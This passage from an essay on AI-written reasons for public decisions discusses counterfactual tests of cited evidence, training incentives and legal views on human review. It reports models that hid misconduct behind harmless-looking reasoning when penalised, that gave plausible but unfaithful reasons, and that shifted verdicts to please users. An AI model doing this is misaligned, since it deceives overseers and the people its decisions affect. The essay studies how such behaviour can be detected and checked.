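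A model can cite real evidence that did not affect its decision, so the system also changes or removes the evidence that supposedly drove the decision and runs the model again. To pass, the model must stop citing any evidence that was removed and adjust its reasons or decision in the expected direction. Torres and colleagues compared the full system with two simpler versions.

| | Model alone | With evidence retrieval | With retrieval and counterfactual checks |
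|---|---|---|---|
| Citations of items that exist | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Appropriate response when cited evidence is removed | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Escalated alerts that were truly suspicious | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The middle column shows that citations are not proof of a model's reasons. Nearly every cited item existed, but the model failed to respond properly in over two-fifths of the removal tests. Adding the checks reduced the failures to about a quarter.

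These results come from synthetic data, because banks rarely share real transactions. The full system was also built to pass tests much like the one used to score it, so some improvement was to be expected. Its reasons go to investigators, who can check them against the file, but the customer may never learn that there was an alert.

Removal would need adapting for Ms Osei. If the council deleted her quote and ran the system again, the system should still refuse her because she would have no evidence at all, so the result wouldn't show whether the quote had mattered. When the reason for a decision is that evidence is missing or too weak, the informative test is to add better evidence, here an invoice. Removal works for reasons that rest on something in the file. If the letter cites new guidance that quotes don't count, the council could remove that guidance and check whether the model still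 treats the question as settled.

### What the reward teaches

Ordinary training mostly rewards good answers, so it does little to make a model describe its own decisions accurately. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) repeats an earlier warning that people treat text trained to accompany a process as a report on that process, though nothing in the training justifies this. Rewarding the model's stated reasons as well can make them less accurate if the reward depends on how they look.

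The council could easily do this by accident. If it trained its model on letters that drew few complaints, or on caseworkers' ratings of how clear and reasonable the reasons seemed, the model would learn to write plausible letters, whether or not they were faithful. If a reason about evidence drew fewer complaints than one about the applicant's district, training would push the model toward citing evidence, whichever had actually affected the decision.

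Experiments suggest that the danger is real. In one, described by Barez and colleagues, researchers penalised a model when its chain of thought revealed misconduct. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and continued the misconduct. In another, researchers penalised inconsistencies between models' reasoning and their answers. This only partly worked because, on complex problems, the models often went back to giving plausible reasons that hadn't caused their answers.

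Hase and Potts avoid the most obvious form of this mistake by rewarding correct predictions about behaviour, whether or not the reasoning looks respectable. An explanation that the model gave in to the user scores well if it is true. But the reward covers only the changes the researchers test. If the council trained its model on altered documents and never altered the district, mentioning the district would not increase the model's reward, and its good results on documents could give auditors false confidence.

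Developers may also have good reason to leave the chain of thought out of training altogether. Anthropic (2025) stated in an update to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought. The internal emails in the census case were good evidence partly because officials hadn't written them to persuade a court, and officials who expect a court to read their emails will choose their words more carefully. Similarly, a chain of thought is better evidence of how a model reached its answer if training hasn't rewarded how it looks, though it may still be incomplete.

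A council could therefore ask its supplier whether the model's training rewarded the content of its reasoning, and if so, what it rewarded. In its own training, the council could reward only the letters, based on whether they correctly predict the model's decisions when it is rerun on altered applications, rather than on whether readers approve of them. If the same model writes the reasoning and the letters, training on the letters could still affect the reasoning. The council should reserve some kinds of altered application for audits, because a model that has learned to explain the facts tested in training may be no better at explaining others.

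## Whether reasons count when no person holds them

Even if the council's letters pass every test so far, Ms Osei could still object that nobody at the council thought about her wheelchair. When a judge decides against someone, at least one person has considered the case and stands behind the reasons. Several legal scholars doubt that reasons can serve their purpose without such a person.

### The case for a human reasoner

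Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, argues that in many cases a person must work out the reasons in response to what the applicant has argued. In Pasquale's view, a legal decision should come from someone who has engaged with the case and has some sense of what a refusal will do to the applicant. A program that predicts the next word has no such sense. Pasquale would still let software make decisions that are both simple and low in stakes, such as refusing a fishing licence, as long as people can appeal to a human reasonably soon. The arithmetic in Ms Osei's case is simple enough to qualify, but the meaning of "committed" isn't, and the stakes aren't low because her rent arrears could lead to eviction.

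A deeper objection than a lack of sympathy is that judging is something a person does, and the opinion only reports it. Judges know when they are weighing evidence, when they are interpreting a rule, and when the law leaves the result open and the choice is theirs to defend. A language model can write passages of each kind that lawyers can't tell from a judge's, but it produces them all in the same way, by predicting the next word, so sounding like a judge is no evidence of judging. The point about evidence seems right, but the argument is less convincing as proof that a model can't judge, because we learn little about the computation behind each word from the fact that the model predicts it.

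Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, start from four purposes that reasons serve in law: better decisions, the chance to challenge them, respect for the people on both sides, and the decision-maker's authority. Much of this depends on a human decision-maker slowing down, fearing reversal and wanting colleagues' approval, and software does none of these things. They also argue that the usual explanation methods give engineers clues but give applicants little they can use to challenge a decision.

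They think machine explanations serve only the last purpose well, and this worries them. GPT-4 could already write coherent explanations for wrong answers, which could lend authority to decisions that don't deserve it. According to a 2017 survey they cite, research on showing how systems operate had levelled off or declined, while research on persuading users and winning their trust had grown sharply.

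Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the better letter, which Ms Osei can understand and use to challenge the refusal. The point about better decisions is harder to answer, because the models Katz and Zamir tested hardly changed their answers when they had to give reasons.

Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, focuses more on how readers will react. Legal systems have always relied on good arguments being scarce, and they were scarce because a trained lawyer needs time to write one. If anyone can generate a persuasive opinion for either side in seconds, a well-argued opinion is no longer a sign that the result is sound. Re predicts that readers may then ignore the reasons and judge a decision by who made it, who applauds it and its likely consequences.

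Re presents this as speculation and also imagines a happier outcome, in which both sides get the best possible arguments and courts must have an AI system write a dissent before they decide. The council could easily copy that idea by having a model write the best case for paying Ms Osei before an officer decides. The gloomier prediction also assumes that reasons matter mainly because they persuade. The council's promise to reconsider if she sends an invoice within 28 days is useful to her even if a machine wrote it, because the council may have to pay her a grant to keep it.

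### Belief, accountability, authority and reply

These arguments combine four claims about an AI system, each of which needs a different answer: that it doesn't believe its reasons, that nobody can hold it to account, that it has no authority over Ms Osei, and that nothing she says in reply can influence it.

Belief matters less than it first appears, because institutions often give reasons that no single person believes. Suppose three officers review Ms Osei's case and disagree about three questions:

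| | Does she really owe the arrears? | Is the repair essential? | Does the quote commit the money? | Result the officer favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | No | Yes | Yes | Refusal |
| Officer B | Yes | No | Yes | Refusal |
| Officer C | Yes | Yes | No | Refusal |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Grant, if they vote on each question |

If they vote on each question separately, they pay her, for reasons that none of them accepts in full. If they vote only on the result, they refuse her, but no majority agrees on the reason. Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. Something similar happens when an agency combines the work of several departments, or when a judge signs an opinion that a clerk drafted.

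The example shows only that no one person has to hold all the reasons. Each officer read the file, and two officers supported each answer in the majority row, so the example doesn't show that reasons count when nobody has thought about any of them.

An officer's belief in the reason given is useful to Ms Osei partly because it suggests that the officer will treat the next quote the same way. The council can give her that assurance about a system that has no beliefs by recording the system's rules and testing it on altered applications. Judges can sincerely give reasons that leave out what influenced their decisions, so belief is an incomplete safeguard in humans too.

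Accountability is a problem only if the council tries to pass it to the software. Nobody can discipline a model or order it to pay a grant, but a court can quash the council's decision, and a regulator can fine the council for breaking data protection law. The council also has the authority that the model lacks. The law that grants this authority determines whether the council may use software to exercise it, because some laws require a particular official to decide in person.

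The most serious claim is that a reply can't change the system's decision. A scoring model has fixed weights, so Ms Osei can change her data but can't argue with the model about what "committed" should mean. A language model can respond to an argument, but it may also change its answer under pressure, like the model that changed its verdict on the doughnut to suit the user.

The council could test this by adding different replies from Ms Osei to the same file. If she writes "I accepted the quote on 3 May, and its terms say I must now pay in full" and attaches the terms and her acceptance, her reply should make a difference, because the documents would show that she has an obligation to pay. If she writes only "I feel very strongly that this is unfair", it should make no difference. If she argues that the rule on quotes is unfair to disabled tenants, somebody at the council has to hear that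 argument, because even a model that passes the test can't respond properly without the power to change the rule.

### Justifications the law would accept

Other scholars think the law can demand reasons from AI systems without first deciding whether the systems hold them. Hadfield, in *Explanation and justification*, observes that affected people seldom care about the mathematics inside a model. A brain scan of a loan officer might accurately show which region helped produce a refusal, but that would be neither a good nor a bad reason to refuse the loan. People want to know whether the decision followed the rules. A bank may refuse a loan because it doesn't expect to make a profit, but not because of the applicant's race, or because the loan officer bet the applications in a poker game and lost.

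Babic and Cohen understand Hadfield to accept any legitimate reason that fits the data, but Hadfield's essay sets a stricter standard. Hadfield thinks causes matter wherever a rule makes them matter, so people also need to know that the decision was not random and did not depend on anything illegitimate. The council would therefore still have to rerun applications with different names and postcodes. Hadfield and colleagues have also been exploring a licensing procedure that would allow an automated system only if human managers could adequately justify its decisions. The managers would have to understand and defend the reasons, whether or not the system understood them.

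*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), which Hadfield also co-wrote, applies the idea to more advanced systems. Requiring officials to give reasons partly makes up for the public's inability to watch them work. The paper suggests that requiring legally valid justifications from AI systems could likewise help where people can no longer supervise them directly. It accepts that current methods of finding a system's reasons are often unreliable. This is a serious difficulty, because when nobody can supervise a system, it is also hard to tell a true justification from a convenient one. The council can at least rerun Ms Osei's application, so the proposal is easier to defend for her case than for the powerful systems it is meant to control.

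Deeks (2019), in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argues that judges should demand explanations of algorithmic results in criminal, administrative and civil cases, and that by doing so they will shape the form those explanations take. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, for example, the judges ruled that a bare formula was not enough and suggested what might be. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that such demands can succeed, because the explanations people have good grounds to want may be difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems. Even so, the demand could be useful, because a court that doesn't get the reasons it requires can set the decision aside.

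Gillis and Simons also prefer justification to explanation, and ask who is justifying what to whom. In Ms Osei's case, the council has to justify its refusal to her. It can use a model to write the justification, but it then has to adopt the reasons as its own.

### When a deployer adopts the reasons

Courts already adopt reasons that other people wrote, such as clerks' drafts, which Re calls "ratified rationalizations". Some judges now use AI in a similar way. In 2023, the English appeal judge Sir Colin Birss said he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and had put the resulting paragraph in his judgment. He could tell it was right because he had been about to write the same thing himself.

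In August 2025, the tax judge Christopher McNall disclosed his use of AI in the First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025). According to Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling*, this appears to be the first published UK judicial decision of its kind. Eleven taxpayers in a dispute over about £15 million wanted the tax authority, HMRC, to hand over documents. McNall used AI mainly to summarise the papers. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate, and did not use AI for legal research. He thought the case suitable because both sides argued entirely in writing and he didn't have to decide whether anyone was honest.

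Re separates an appeal decision into the rule, the result and the written opinion, and asks whether the judge handles each one alone, takes guidance from AI or delegates the work to it. The table applies these distinctions to four arrangements, including a plan for unemployment appeals in Nevada that Pasquale describes.

| Arrangement | Rule | Result | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birss | Judge | Judge | AI wrote a paragraph whose content he already knew |
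| McNall | Judge | Judge | Judge, with help from AI summaries |
| Nevada's plan | AI proposes | AI proposes | AI drafts; an official signs or revises |
| An officer presses "refuse" and a model writes the letter | AI, in effect | Officer | AI |

In the last arrangement, if the officer never said why the quote was not enough, the model had to supply the rule. The arrangement would then look safer than it is because a person chose the result.

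Pasquale rejects the comparison with clerks, partly because the law can require deciders to apply their own minds. In *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian minister had to consider submissions about a proposed bridge at a site sacred to Aboriginal women. He relied on a summary, and the court held that this was not enough. Officials could help him find out what the submissions contained, but he could not "simply rely on an assessment of their worth made by others". Pasquale accepts that a minister with hundreds of pages to consider needn't read every one, but thinks the core arguments need careful attention.

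McNall's method seems compatible with that standard, since he could hardly have checked the summaries without reading the papers. The duty in *Tickner* came from a statute, so it wouldn't bind an English council. However, Pasquale reports that UK and Australian courts may also hear challenges to officials who rely on technology so heavily that they don't exercise their own discretion.

What the officer adopts also matters. Suppose a scoring model marked Ms Osei down for her postcode, and a language model wrote a letter giving her quote as the reason. If the officer only checks that the letter is sensible, the officer has adopted a false account of the scoring model's decision. But if the officer ignores the score, reads her application and is equally free to pay her, the officer has made a new decision. Her quote can then be the real reason, although the draft letter may have influenced the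 officer.

### When a signature is only a formality

McNall wrote that the decision had his name at the end and that the judgment in it was entirely his. He relied on a test from the Upper Tribunal's *Medpro Healthcare Limited & Anor v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), under which a fair reading of a decision must make clear that the judge used independent judgment. (As Craggs and McKay (2026), in *Back to Square One*, explain, the Court of Appeal has since restored a stricter approach to late appeals, which was a different issue in that case.)

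His decision shows several signs of independent thought. He noticed that the taxpayers had eight documents from 2002 that were missing from HMRC's list, doubted that HMRC had searched properly, and chose a middle course between the two sides. But a language model could write passages like these, so the text alone can't prove that a person did the thinking. Evidence of what the person read and did is more useful.

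Under Nevada's plan, an official's signature on a ruling might not show that the official had reviewed the evidence. A Google AI tool would read hearing transcripts and evidence and draft a ruling on each unemployment claim, cutting the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. An official who agreed with the draft would only have to sign it, but one who disagreed would have to revise it, and the department would then investigate the discrepancy. Agreeing would therefore take much less work, and nobody can read a long transcript in five minutes. Critics warned that a court might be unable to correct the resulting mistakes, because it can't substitute its own judgment for the official's.

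Courts have had similar failures. Pasquale cites a report that the staff of two US federal judges used AI to draft orders that misquoted state law, mentioned people who were not in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants. Anyone who compared those drafts with the case files should have noticed the errors.

The legal scholar Adam Samaha has considered "thoughtfulness audits" to detect rubber-stamping, but has reservations about them. Rubber-stamping is hard to define and verify, audits cost money, and the people who want them often lack the power to impose them. The council can avoid part of the problem by testing which mistakes officers catch instead of measuring how hard they think. If an officer signs 98 of 100 drafts, the drafts may be excellent or the officer may not be reading them. The council could add ten drafts with serious mistakes, such as a letter requesting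 an invoice already in the file, and withhold them from applicants. An officer who signs most of those isn't reviewing drafts adequately.

The officer also needs the original application, enough time to read it, and the power to change the result without having to justify a change more fully than signing off on it. A letter could then truthfully tell Ms Osei, "An officer read your application and your quote and made this decision." That would be more useful to her than "A human reviewed this decision", which could be true of a review that took five seconds.

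The council can't give every application this much attention if it receives thousands. But if the system applies published guidance that an officer has settled, such as a rule on quotes, a person has considered the reason, even though nobody has considered each letter. This works only if tests show that the system follows the guidance, and only for arguments that the guidance answers. When an applicant raises a new argument, an officer should read her application before anyone refuses it.
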